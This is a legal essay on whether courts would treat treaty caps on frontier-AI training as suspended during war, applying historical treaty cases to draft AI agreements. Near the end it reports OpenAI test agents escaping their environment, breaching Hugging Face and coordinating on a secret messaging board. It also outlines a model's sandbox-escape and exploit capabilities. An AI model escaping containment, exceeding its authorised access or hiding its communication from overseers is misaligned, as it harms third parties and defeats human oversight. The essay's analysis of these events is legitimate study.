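# Would Courts Treat Treaty Limits on Frontier AI as Suspended by War?

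## What the treaty limits would be and how a court would meet them

When states go to war with each other, some treaties between them end, some are suspended until peace returns, and some remain binding. In the era of the two world wars, national courts had to decide which of these had happened to a given treaty, usually because a litigant was relying on it and its text did not settle the question. Courts could face the same question if states agreed to limit frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day), did not address war in the agreement, and then fought each other. A court in one of those states might have to decide whether the limits still applied to the parties before it.

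States can settle in advance what happens to their treaty obligations if a party goes to war by writing a provision called a war clause. If the treaty has one, a judge mostly has to read it. Otherwise, the judge has to consider what kind of promise the states made, whether keeping it interferes with fighting, what the parties probably intended, and what the judge's own government has done about the treaty since the war began.

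If war lifts the limits, a company in a belligerent state may train any model it can afford to, and states that stayed out of the war may lose a protection they bargained for. If the limits stay in place, a court could end up punishing its own country's developers for building something the enemy might be building too. No court has ruled on such a treaty, because none is in force, so any account of how judges would treat one is an inference from cases about other kinds of treaty.

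### Where AI diplomacy stands

As of 10 November 2026, no treaty capped the training of frontier AI. The nearest thing was a set of talks between the United States and China. In September, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two governments had agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House expected to meet by November. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general.) *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quoted both governments' announcements, which match closely except that Beijing's uses "AI" where Washington's uses "SI". The two sides will "exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a channel for telling each other about incidents. The quoted passages do not cap training, restrict deployment or provide for inspectors.

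According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to swap best practices for testing advanced models before release. He said that a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, beside the Asia-Pacific summit of 18–19 November, would take the dialogue forward, but that nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails. A court could probably do little with commitments like these in wartime, because a promise to exchange views gives a private litigant almost nothing to plead, whether or not war suspends it.

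### The limits in the drafts

Only drafts from outside government spell out what a cap would contain. The most detailed comes from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers argue that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) consists of fifteen articles with commentary. The team offers the text as an illustration and describes its numbers as guesses. It also outlines stages by which states might reach such an agreement. Secure channels between American and Chinese AI officials belong to the second stage and negotiations on a training ban to the third, so the diplomacy of 2026 has reached roughly one item in the second stage.

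The draft's central limit is a cap on the size of training runs. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, and engineers measure the size of a run by its total number of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations, or FLOP. Under Article IV, each party promises not to carry out any training run above 10^24 FLOP and not to let anyone in its jurisdiction do so. The cap is low enough that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, would have exceeded it, at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the party must first report the plan, with all the code and data, to the treaty's technical body. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing before it starts, and the technical body may monitor it. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission. The technical body can authorise exceptions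 for activities such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, but the treaty's Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, can veto them.

Article II also requires the parties to presume that anyone who develops AI beyond the limits without authorisation was aiming for superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A developer that exceeded the cap for ordinary commercial reasons would therefore start its defence at a disadvantage.

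Since nobody can see a training run from outside, Scher and colleagues base the rest of the system on chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a declared facility, open to monitoring, within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force. They chose this threshold to exempt hobbyists while still catching cheats. On their assumptions, 16 such chips reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10^24. Parties could also request challenge inspections, which are on-demand visits to suspected sites.

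This draft places fewer limits on deployment, meaning putting a trained model into use. The parties promise never to deploy superintelligence, but people may keep running models that existed before the agreement, even those trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Further training on such models is separately capped at 10^23 FLOP.

The approval rule would cause a problem in a war between the United States and China, because every training run in the middle band, in any party's territory, needs a signature from both. If the treaty stayed in force, either government could block every such run in the other's country by withdrawing its inspectors. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a sister version of the text on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would be less vulnerable to this. It has the same FLOP limits, but an international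 agency reviews the runs, a developer may take 30 days of silence from the agency as approval, and a fifteen-member council decides most things by majority.

Miotti (2023), *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, is an older and much shorter draft that is stricter about use. It also sets the ceiling at 10^24 FLOP, with a regulated band that begins at 10^21. It would require states to prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of any system above the ceiling, "civilian or military", with no exception for existing models. By MIRI's count there were between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 by mid-2025, so Miotti's text would ban many ordinary products. The draft is vaguer about verification. States would report their large concentrations of hardware and negotiate later about independent investigators and an agency to enforce the treaty.

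### Silence about war

Neither draft contains a war clause. The terms "war", "armed conflict" and "hostilities" do not appear in the fifteen articles of the MIRI text, in either version. In Miotti's treaty, "war" appears once, in the preamble, where he compares the risks of AI to those of nuclear war. Both drafts let a state withdraw after giving notice, twelve months in MIRI's and six in Miotti's, but a right to withdraw is not a rule about what happens to the treaty if war breaks out.

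MIRI's Article XII comes closest to addressing war between parties. It permits "Protective Actions", including cyber operations and military strikes on AI hardware, against any state trying to build superintelligence, whether or not it is a party. The other parties agree not to treat a proportionate action of this kind as aggression. The article therefore provides for force between parties and is worded as though the treaty would continue through it. But it is limited to stopping superintelligence and cannot be used as a pretext for wider military aims, so it does not cover a war over territory or trade.

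It is unclear how much to read into the silence. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* acknowledges in its introduction that its writers are not well versed in international law, and both groups expected governments to negotiate a final text. Negotiators might quickly add a war clause. They might also avoid the subject, since a clause suspending the limits in wartime would draw attention to a way out, and a clause keeping them in force could lead a government to lose its military's support.

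Because AI training is fast, the silence is more serious than it would be in a treaty about inheritance, for example. Scher and colleagues calculate that 100,000 H100-class chips reach 10^24 FLOP in 10,000 seconds, a little under three hours. At the same rate, a run a hundred times larger takes less than twelve days. If war lifts the cap even briefly, a forbidden model can be trained before a court has scheduled its first hearing, and it will still exist when peace returns.

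### Some legal terms

Courts dealing with treaties and war distinguish executory obligations from executed provisions. An executory obligation is a promise that a state has yet to perform or must keep performing. An executed provision has already been carried out. If a treaty transfers a province from one state to another, that part of the treaty is executed once the handover takes place. A promise to let the other side's ships use a harbour remains executory for as long as it lasts. A single article can contain both kinds. If an article requires a party to move chips into a declared facility and keep them there under monitoring, the first duty is executed once the chips have been moved, but the second remains executory.

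A vested right is a right, usually in property, that a person already holds when war begins. The outcome of a case can depend on whether someone had inherited a house under a treaty before the war, which is a vested right, or only hoped to inherit one later, which is an expectation.

Suspension stops an obligation from binding during the war but allows it to bind again afterwards, while termination ends it permanently. Older judgments often call termination abrogation or annulment. The distinction may matter little to a defendant on trial during the war, but once there is peace, a suspended cap can revive without the new treaty that a terminated one needs.

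The last term, "implementing statute", means a national law that carries out a treaty and binds people within the state. Treaties are promises between governments, and whether one can bind a private company without such a law varies from country to country. Scher and colleagues expect states to pass these laws, and point to the 1998 US statute that applied the Chemical Weapons Convention to American companies. Article IX of their proposed treaty obliges each party to pass whatever laws it needs to penalise forbidden research. This complicates any argument that war suspends the limits, because a statute is an act of the national legislature and does not obviously lapse when the treaty behind it is suspended.

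### States A, B and C

A court would consider the treaty only in a particular case, such as when a defendant seeks an acquittal or an owner wants property back. Suppose States A, B and C are parties to an AI treaty with MIRI's limits and no war clause. A has passed an implementing statute that makes it a crime to exceed the training cap and an offence to obstruct inspectors. A and B go to war over a border, so Article XII has no bearing on the war, and A's government openly acknowledges that a state of war exists. C stays neutral, which matters because A made its promises to C as well as to B, and C has not released A from them. Three disputes then reach A's courts.

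The first is a prosecution. Some weeks into the war, a private developer in A trains a model with 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the cap, without authorisation. Prosecutors charge the developer under the implementing statute. The developer admits the training run but argues that the war suspended the cap, so there was no limit to break.

The next claim is for property. Before the war, a company in A surrendered a cluster of several hundred chips to comply with the treaty, and the chips went to a larger monitored facility. The company now argues that the treaty has stopped operating and that A has no ground for keeping them. The result may depend on what "surrendered" meant. The plan by Scher and colleagues lets private owners keep their chips in such facilities and use them remotely for permitted work. It also allows governments to buy chips outright, and its Executive Council can order a state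 that has broken the treaty to give up hardware. If the company kept title, it is asking for its own property back, but if it sold the chips, it is asking the court to undo a completed sale.

In the remaining case, a data-centre operator in A turns away a treaty inspection team that includes an inspector from B, who is now an enemy national, and one from neutral C. The operator argues that no state can expect its citizens to show the enemy around its computing facilities during a war. A's regulator has never withdrawn the inspection rules, and it asks the court to enforce them.

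## Vested rights and continuing promises

A judge in State A would probably begin by sorting the treaty's provisions into those the state had already carried out, those under which somebody held property, and those that were still only promises. The judge would then ask whether a limit on AI gets in the way of the war. Most of the reasoning comes from three judgments about treaties between Britain and the United States. All three deal with the War of 1812, although the last dates from 1929.

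### Land in Vermont

In 1761 the governor of New Hampshire, acting for the British king, granted land for a new town, New Haven, in what later became Vermont. One of the grant's 68 shares went to the Society for the Propagation of the Gospel in Foreign Parts, an English missionary corporation. The Society never took possession. In October 1794 Vermont's legislature gave the Society's land to the towns where it lay, to pay for schools, and in 1800 New Haven's officers granted a perpetual lease of part of it to William Wheeler for $5.50 a year. The Society sued to get the land back.

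According to the official report of *Society for the Propagation of the Gospel v. Town of New Haven* (1823), Daniel Webster argued for the town that the War of 1812 had ended the treaties protecting British landowners, and the rights derived from them, because the 1814 peace treaty had not revived them. Justice Bushrod Washington rejected this argument for a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court. He said Vermont's 1794 act had been void from the start because it contradicted the 1783 peace treaty. The Society therefore still held its title when the war began, and nothing in the trial verdict showed that anyone had confiscated the land during the war.

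Washington also answered that the end of a treaty cannot take away property rights that have already vested under it, and he thought this answer "still more decisive." He compared a treaty's end to the repeal of a statute. If a legislature repeals its inheritance law, people who have already inherited under that law keep what they have.

The Society could have won on that ground alone, but Washington also denied that war automatically ends treaties. He accepted that war might end some kinds of treaty, but thought it monstrous to suppose that the treaty of 1783, which fixed the borders of the United States and acknowledged its independence, had lapsed when the country fought Britain again. He wrote that treaties that stipulate permanent rights, aim at perpetuity and deal with war as well as peace are "at most, only suspended" while the war lasts.

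These two propositions would help different litigants in an AI case. The rule about vested property holds even if the treaty has ended, so an owner of chips could rely on it without arguing that the treaty survived. A neutral state that wanted the training cap to resume after the war would need the passage about suspension, which concerns the treaty itself, and would have to show that the parties meant the cap to be permanent.

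England's Court of Chancery came to the same conclusion in Sutton v. Sutton (1830), which concerned Article IX of the 1794 Jay Treaty between Britain and the United States. Article IX allowed British subjects who held land in America and Americans who held land in British territory to keep it, sell it or leave it to their heirs, and neither they nor their heirs would count as aliens with respect to that land. The court considered it reasonable to protect these landholdings after the split because the two peoples had once belonged to a single empire. The protection extended to heirs and buyers, so the court inferred that the parties meant it to be permanent and not to "depend upon the continuance of a state of peace".

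Chancery's reasoning rests on what the parties intended, and it protects some people whom the rule about vested property does not. An heir whose relative dies after war breaks out had no vested right when the war began, but a promise that the parties meant to be permanent would still cover that heir.

### The crossing at Niagara

Mary Cook, born in Scotland, and Antonio Danelon, born in Italy, lived at Niagara Falls, Ontario. Danelon had crossed into the United States every day for more than a year to work, using an identification card, and Cook had done the same for three weeks. On 1 December 1927 American immigration officers turned them both away. The Immigration Act of 1924 treated them as immigrants, subject to national quotas, unless they were visiting temporarily for business or pleasure, and a departmental regulation excluded paid labour from that exception. An appeals court sided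 with the workers, influenced by Article III of the Jay Treaty, which allowed British subjects and American citizens to pass freely over the border "at all times".

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Karnuth v. United States Ex Rel. Albro* (1929), Justice George Sutherland held that the War of 1812 had ended Article III. Cook and Danelon, who were turned back more than a century after that war, relied on the two land cases. Sutherland replied that Article IX dealt with existing rights, "vested and permanent in character", whereas the treaty itself had created the privilege of crossing, which was not binding apart from the treaty and depended on mutual trust. He called the privilege "wholly promissory and prospective" and said it "necessarily ceases to operate in a state of war", because the movement of one country's people into the other's territory is inconsistent with hostility and would allow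 treasonable dealings with the enemy.

Articles III and IX belonged to the same treaty, but on Sutherland's account war ended only Article III. Lawyers call this separability, meaning that some provisions of a treaty can fall while others remain in force. On that principle, a judge could let an AI treaty's inspections lapse without releasing developers from its training cap.

The International Law Commission, a UN body that drafts rules for states to consider, later proposed a stricter approach. Its 2008 draft articles, in the UN's *Effects of Armed Conflicts on Treaties*, assume that if war ends or suspends a treaty, it ends or suspends the whole treaty. An exception is possible only if the affected clauses can operate separately, if they were not an essential basis of the other parties' consent, and if continuing with the rest would not be unjust. The preamble to the AI treaty drafted by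 Scher and colleagues states that the agreement's stability depends on the ability to verify every party's compliance. A government that had signed it would struggle to argue that inspection was not an essential basis of the other parties' consent.

### Where "executory" comes from

The opinion in *Karnuth v. United States ex rel. Albro* never uses the word "executory", so restating it as a rule that war ends executory provisions and spares executed ones goes beyond its wording. Sutherland listed the obligations that, by fairly common agreement, remain in force: rules for what states must do in wartime, treaties of cession and boundary, rights to hold and pass on land, and "provisions which represent completed acts". When a German journal of international law reprinted the case in 1931, its summary rendered that last phrase as provisions that the parties had already carried out, which is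 close to what a common-law lawyer means by "executed".

The treaty writers whom Sutherland quoted did not use the term in those passages either. The English jurist John Westlake set apart "transitory or dispositive" treaties, including those that establish a permanent state of affairs, such as a boundary. The French jurist Paul Fauchille considered a treaty's purpose and thought that war extinguished treaties meant to maintain peaceful relations, including those of commerce and navigation. William Hall divided treaties into numbered classes and would have treated one class as annulled for simplicity, leaving the parties to renew whatever they wanted when they made peace.

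Judges regularly used "executory" in cases about private contracts between people whose countries had gone to war. Diamond's *The Effect of War on Pre-Existing Contracts Involving Enemy Nationals* (1944) applied the term to contracts on which someone still owed the main performance, such as delivering goods. If one side had fully performed and the other owed only money, the remaining obligation was a debt. War suspended the debt, and the creditor could collect it after the peace.

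*Tait et al. v. New York Life Ins. Co.* (1873), from the federal circuit court in western Tennessee, shows how harsh the rule could be. In 1854 Dr Samuel Bond of Tennessee insured his life for $5,000 with a New York company, and paid an annual premium of $224.50 through an agent in Memphis. The agent, cut off from New York by the Civil War, refused the premium due in October 1861. Bond died the following August. His representatives sued, but Judge Emmons held that the policy had ended the moment Bond and the company became public enemies.

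Emmons reasoned that a debt needs no further act from anyone, so a court can suspend it without harming the nation. Keeping an insurance policy alive, he argued, took constant business across the lines, and a payout would have created new wealth within the enemy's reach. He also denied that debts were spared out of charity. That limit on war had come "not from the pulpit, but from the workshop and the counting-house", because commerce would be impossible if each war wiped out what people owed.

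Emmons acknowledged a run of recent decisions against him on life insurance, and by 1944 Diamond reported that the overwhelming weight of authority was against Emmons's view. Diamond also doubted the general rule that war abrogates every executory contract with an enemy. American judges had often announced it, but he found that they had not needed so broad a rule to decide their cases. He concluded that American courts usually suspended such contracts, and ended them only when delay would defeat the contract's purpose or when keeping it in suspense would hamper the war. English courts usually ended them. A judge who took the word "executory" from contract law would therefore still have to choose between suspension and termination.

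The reasons behind the contract rule also fit an AI treaty awkwardly. Judges were trying to stop citizens from dealing with the enemy or enriching it. A developer who obeys a training cap sends the enemy nothing and need not communicate with anyone in the enemy country. Diamond describes what is probably the closest comparison, a First World War joint venture to ship American cotton to a neutral port and hold it there for an enemy firm until peace. A court held that the war had ended the arrangement because performance would have kept a warring nation from using its own resources. A training cap similarly limits State A's use of its own chips. But the objection then is that the promise hampers the war, and the fact that it is still unperformed adds little to that objection.

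### Sorting the AI limits

Applying these cases to AI limits is inference, but the draft by Scher and colleagues is detailed enough to try it on.

The training cap is the clearest continuing promise in the draft, because a state never finishes keeping it. The promise has no binding force between states apart from the treaty, and nobody's property depends on it, so by Sutherland's description it belongs in the same category as the right to cross at Niagara. That might not help the developer in State A. When Cook and Danelon could no longer rely on the treaty, an immigration statute still kept them out. Similarly, a developer who persuaded a court that the cap had lapsed would still face the charge under A's implementing statute.

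The limits on deployment are also continuing promises, both the promise in Article I never to deploy superintelligence and Miotti's wider ban on possessing or using any model above the ceiling. The MIRI draft lets people go on running models that existed before the treaty, but their ownership of those models does not come from the treaty and would continue if it ended. Under Miotti's text, an owner might have had to delete such a model. The deletion would be an executed act that no ruling could reverse, although the owner might be free to train the model again if the ban lapsed.

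Inspection most closely resembles the facts of *Karnuth*, because both involve foreigners entering a country under a treaty. The duty to admit the next team of inspectors is executory, while past visits are executed. A cannot take back a report or a copy of a partly trained model that it has already sent to the treaty's technical body. But the body's duty to keep such material secure lasts as long as it holds the material, so that duty is executory too. A government that argues that war ends every executory provision might free itself from inspections but lose the treaty's protection for the secrets it has already handed over.

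A state that has destroyed chips to comply with the treaty has already performed that obligation. Scher and colleagues' precedent for limits set below what states already have is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships. Scrapping a ship is an executed act, while a promise not to replace it is a continuing obligation. Likewise, an owner could not recover destroyed chips, but could buy replacements if the continuing limits were no longer in force.

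Licences, meaning the inspectors' written approvals for mid-sized runs, are harder to classify as vested rights or continuing promises. The approval is complete once the inspectors sign it, but the run it permits is still to come, and the technical body keeps control over that run. The run may use only techniques from an approved list, and the developer may make only small changes that the body has cleared in advance. If monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour, the body can order a pause.

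A permission that someone else can halt at any time is not much like title to land. The U.S. Supreme Court found no vested right even though Danelon had been crossing on his identification card for more than a year. A court would therefore probably treat an approval for an unfinished run as executory. If the developer had finished the run before the war, it would have a stronger claim to protection of the resulting model as property, because it had made the model lawfully and already held it.

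The point would matter most if war suspended only part of the treaty. If all the limits were suspended, a developer would not need approval. But if the approval rule survived and B's inspectors had gone home, an approval signed before the war might be the only one the developer could get.

### The surrendered chips

The company's chances of getting its chips back from the monitored facility depend on what happened to the title.

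If the company sold the chips to the government, it probably cannot recover them, even if the treaty was the reason for the sale. Justice Washington compared the end of a treaty to the repeal of a statute, which does not return property that changed owners while the law was in force. A's government now holds the vested right, and the company is in much the same position as the town in *New Haven*, which also hoped that the end of a treaty would change who owned the property. If A has not yet paid, the company has a better claim to the price, which is a debt. The usual reason for suspending debts in wartime would not apply, because neither party to the sale is an enemy.

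The company may instead have kept title. Its ownership would then predate the treaty and survive the treaty's end. A could concede this and still keep the chips where they are by showing that the duty to hold large clusters in monitored facilities still applied. That duty is a continuing promise, but classifying it that way does not settle whether war lifts it. The implementing statute might also require monitoring regardless of the treaty's status. A court could confirm that the company owns the chips, but it would not yet have a basis for ordering their return.

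The Executive Council might instead have ordered A to give up the chips as a penalty. The outcome would then depend on how far A had carried out the order when war began. Chips that had already passed to a new owner would stay with that owner. If A had not yet taken the chips from the company, the order would be an unperformed obligation, and the company could argue that it no longer bound A because of the war.

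Vested title protects an owner only against the argument that the treaty's end took the property away. In *New Haven*, Justice Washington noted that the verdict did not show a wartime confiscation, which suggests that a confiscation might have changed the result. A government at war might well have emergency powers to requisition AI chips. If it used those powers, the argument about the treaty would give the company little protection.

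### How much the label decides

Sorting vested rights from continuing promises helps a good deal with the property claim but much less with the prosecution and the refused inspection, because almost every treaty term that people would dispute during a war is a promise about the future.

Sutherland's own list of survivors shows the difficulty, because it opens with rules for wartime conduct, most of which states have not begun to perform when war breaks out. In a commentary, the International Law Commission quoted A.D. McNair, a British authority on treaties, who found "abundant evidence" that treaties expressly regulating the parties' relations during a war remain in force during it. Such treaties are as prospective as anything in the Jay Treaty. Even Article IX was prospective, since it protected heirs and buyers whom nobody could have named in 1794. Westlake would have spared postal unions,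 which consist almost entirely of promises to keep providing a service.

Under the International Law Commission's 2008 draft, a treaty continues, in whole or in part, if its subject matter implies that it should, regardless of whether the parties have already performed it. An annex lists twelve categories as a guide. One of them, permanent regimes and boundaries, overlaps with the old idea of completed acts. Most of the others consist largely of continuing promises, including treaties on human rights, the environment and shared rivers. The annex also includes treaties of friendship and commerce, although Sutherland had put treaties of amity among those that war absolutely annuls. It has no category for arms control, which is probably the kind of treaty closest to an AI cap. The United Nations' *Articles on the Effects of Armed Conflicts on Treaties*, a later note, explains that armed conflict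 does not by itself end or suspend treaties, although some, such as commercial treaties, may lapse or be suspended because of their nature. It also describes the leading cases in national courts as "not always crystal-clear".

The distinction between executed and executory provisions still has some use. When a state has finished performing, no court has to order anyone to cooperate with an enemy, and reversing the performance would upset people who have relied on it. An executory provision still requires performance, which can conflict with the war, so a judge has reason to check whether it does.

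Sutherland seems to have reasoned in roughly this way. Besides calling Article III "promissory and prospective," he explained that free passage was inconsistent with hostility and gave the danger of treasonable contact as a reason. If Article III had instead limited the size of ships each country could build, that promise would also have been prospective and created by the treaty, but nobody would have had to cross a border to keep it. His argument about contact with the enemy would not have applied. The training cap is a promise of that sort, so a court would need to find some other conflict between the cap and the war before releasing a developer from it. New York's highest court had already made compatibility with hostilities the test for treaty provisions in Techt v. Hughes (1920), nine years before Sutherland wrote.

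## Whether training and deployment limits are compatible with war

### Sara Techt's inheritance

James Hannigan, an American citizen who owned real estate in New York City, died without a will on 27 December 1917, leaving two daughters, Sara Techt and Elizabeth Hughes. Sara had married a citizen of Austria-Hungary in 1911 and had taken his nationality under a 1907 act of Congress, although the couple lived in the United States. The United States and Austria-Hungary had gone to war twenty days before her father died. The government never questioned her loyalty, but she was now legally an enemy, and New York's highest court had to decide whether she could inherit.

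State law allowed "alien friends" to inherit land. In *Techt v. Hughes*, Judge Benjamin Cardozo (1920) held that the claimant did not qualify because she was the subject of a country at war with the United States, however peaceably she lived. Her claim therefore depended on an 1848 convention with Austria. Where local law would bar an heir from the other country from inheriting land, the convention gave the heir two years to sell it and withdraw the proceeds. Cardozo read this as granting ownership on condition of a timely sale. If the convention was still in force, it overrode state law.

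Techt had no vested right when war broke out, because her father was still alive and she had only an expectation of inheriting. Cardozo acknowledged that this set her apart from the landowners in *New Haven* and *Sutton*, whose rights had vested before the War of 1812, but he upheld her claim. On his reasoning, a treaty provision can survive the start of a war as a continuing promise and create new rights during the war. A training cap therefore does not lapse merely because it is a promise about the future.

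### How Cardozo tested the convention

Cardozo declined to rule on the convention as a whole. He thought courts should not denounce entire treaties, and should examine a provision only when an actual dispute depends on it. Even if the rest of the treaty had lapsed, that would not settle whether the disputed provision survived. But he accepted that a provision may conflict with the war because it belongs to "an inseparable scheme", even if nothing in the provision itself does.

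Cardozo then looked at what the provision did and paid little attention to what the treaty was called. The 1848 convention extended an older treaty of commerce and navigation, and several respected writers held that war ends or at least suspends commercial treaties, since commerce is a form of friendly dealing. Cardozo replied that a clause about inheriting land does not become a commercial provision just because it appears in a commercial treaty, and he warned judges against "being misled by labels".

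The central question was whether the provision was "inconsistent with the policy or safety of the nation in the emergency of war". Cardozo answered it mostly by looking at what the government had done since the war began. Congress had left peaceful enemy residents free to buy and sell property. President Wilson had proclaimed that they could go about their lives and work undisturbed. Three days before the judgment, Congress had ordered an official custodian to return seized property to certain owners, including American-born women who had married Germans or Austro-Hungarians before April 1917. Even if Techt had lived in enemy territory, the custodian would have held her land and kept the proceeds of any sale within the country. Cardozo found nothing in her inheritance that conflicted with American policy or hindered the war.

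If a provision does conflict with the war, he wrote, courts should refuse to enforce it only as far as "the needs of the occasion" require. No formula obliged them "to nullify the whole or nothing". All of this applied only if the legislature and the executive had not suspended or ended the treaty themselves.

Cardozo complained that the books on the subject held "few precepts for the judge" and that nobody who studied them could feel sure of having chosen the right path. *Techt* also concerned only one resident's share of some city property, which could not affect the outcome of the war. Applying his test to a limit on what a country at war may build would extend the case considerably.

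### The rules of 1912

Cardozo drew support from the *Règlement concernant les effets de la guerre sur les traités*, which the Institut de Droit International, an association of international lawyers, adopted at Christiania (now Oslo) in 1912. The *Règlement* starts from the position that the outbreak of war does not affect the existence of treaties between the belligerents. Under Article 4, which Cardozo quoted in French, belligerents must keep observing any surviving treaty that remains practicable to perform. They may depart from it only as far, and for as long, as the necessities of war require.

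War may prevent two countries from exchanging mail, but a state can always comply with a training cap by not training the model. The argument would therefore be about necessity, which is a stricter standard than usefulness. Almost any resource is useful in a long war, so few treaty limits would survive if usefulness were enough.

Article 2 might end the AI treaty before a judge reached Article 4. It lists the treaties that war terminates outright, including alliances, protectorates, guarantees and, generally, treaties of a political nature. A pact in which rival powers restrain a strategic technology through a joint council is political in the ordinary sense of the word. But most of the treaties the article names commit one state to support another or accept its control, and a promise by every party to refrain from something does neither. Article 3 also makes the result depend on a treaty's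 contents. If only some clauses are political, only those lapse, unless the treaty is indivisible. A judge who followed Cardozo would probably look past the label "political" to the treaty's substance, but one inclined to release the developer could rely heavily on the word.

The same article terminates any treaty whose application or interpretation directly caused the war. States A and B are fighting over a border, so this rule would not end their AI treaty. If A had instead attacked B because it suspected B of secret training runs, and had said so beforehand, the treaty would have ended between them on the first day of the war. Neutral states would have particular reason to want the cap to continue during such a war.

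### The developer's argument

The developer in State A, on trial for its training run of 10^26 FLOP, can use the war as a defence only if A's implementing statute depends on the treaty. If the statute punishes only runs above the treaty limit "in force at the time", the court would have to decide whether that limit is compatible with the war between A and B.

Counsel for the developer would argue that the cap withholds a military capability from a state at war. In *Techt*, keeping the treaty did not hinder the war effort. A training cap would deny A's armed forces every model that needs a larger run, just when such models would be most useful to them. Cardozo, explaining why neither citizens nor aliens may trade with the enemy, wrote that a sovereign will not allow "its military operations to be hampered by those whom it controls". He was writing about merchants, but counsel would reply that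 enforcing the cap against A's laboratories would hamper the war far more than a merchant could.

The developer would have good evidence from 2026, at least on cyber operations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) announced that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework, its own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model qualifies if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if, given only a broad goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on well-defended targets and carry it out from start to finish.

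In expert-led tests, Astra built an attack on a hardened browser. When the browser opened a file, the attack escaped the sandbox that confines code from websites and ran commands on the computer itself. Astra also chained several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. OpenAI then tested it on 20 recent, serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs web programs in Chrome. Astra succeeded much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously undisclosed flaws.

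An army could use such a model to attack or to defend. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes more capable models as both strengthening defences and enabling attacks "at unprecedented speed and scale". The defensive use may be the better legal argument for suspending the limits, because Cardozo asked about the nation's safety. If B has a model that can find the weak points in A's power grid, A's safety may depend on having a model that finds them first.

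OpenAI was assessing its own product, and its published tests covered hacking, not what such a model would add to targeting, logistics or weapons design. On wider military value, counsel could quote the cap's drafters, Scher and colleagues, who wrote in 2025 that a superintelligence might give its makers "unrivalled economic, military, or technological power" if it did what they wanted. They also counted capabilities that weaken deterrence and encourage first strikes as dangers of advanced AI, and suggested that other agreements might treat AI data centres as military facilities. These are forecasts, but a prosecutor could hardly argue that the cap has no military importance when its drafters justified it partly by the power it would hold back.

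Their figures also give a rough idea of how much the cap would hold A back. They cite a historical trend in which the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, it would be a little over four years before a capped run could match the developer's 10^26 FLOP run. That is longer than the United States fought in either world war. The treaty also restricts research into more efficient training, so the gap might take longer to close, or never close.

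The enemy may also be violating the treaty. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States had paused on its own in 2025, the nearest Chinese company would have caught up in about six months. A country with a similar lead could lose it that quickly by obeying treaty limits that its enemy had abandoned.

The developer could also argue from Cardozo's inseparable scheme. If the war has stopped A and B from sending inspectors into each other's territory, counsel could cite the preamble's reliance on verification and argue that the cap stopped applying when the inspections stopped, regardless of the cap's own military effect.

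### The prosecution's argument

Prosecutors would begin by arguing that the cap requires little. Complying with it involves no contact with the enemy and no trade that could add to B's resources, so the objections behind *Karnuth* and the wartime contract cases do not apply.

The cap also restrains B. In *Techt*, Cardozo pointed out that protecting Austrian heirs in New York preserved the same right for Americans with claims to land in Austria. He thought a privilege of equal value to both sides was probably meant to last. A limit on B's models matters to A at least as much in war as in peace. If A's courts declare the cap incompatible with war, B's courts can do the same, leaving A with no legal restraint on B's training runs.

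One weakness of the comparison is that the stakes are higher with an AI cap. Cardozo cited no evidence that Austrian courts were protecting American heirs, and he could do without it because, at worst, some Americans would have lost their inheritances. If B secretly breaks the cap, A could lose the war, so a judge would probably want to know whether B was complying.

The history of enemy aliens in Cardozo's opinion contains a model for this kind of conditional restraint. Under Magna Carta, if war broke out while enemy merchants were in England, officials were to detain them unharmed until the king learned how the enemy was treating English merchants, and to keep them safe if the English were safe. A court could similarly hold A's developers to the cap as long as the government had no sign of large runs in B. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres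 as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalent chips. At the speed they assume, a cluster of that size would need almost four months to match the developer's run, so A might have some warning.

The prosecution's other main argument is that the cap protects A from its own systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped the environment where the company was testing their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July and later said it was also checking the effect on other third parties. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups, analysed the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that they concentrated on how the agents had worked together through a secret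 messaging board. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's technical report showed that the company had missed, and failed to act on, several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments.

This happened in peacetime, at a company that knew it was testing dangerous skills. A government at war would be in more of a hurry and would want to connect its models to the most important networks. A model that went beyond its assigned targets could damage A's own hospitals or power supply, or attack neutral C and give C a reason to join the war. A promise that keeps such models from existing could be consistent with A's safety even if A gives up some military power.

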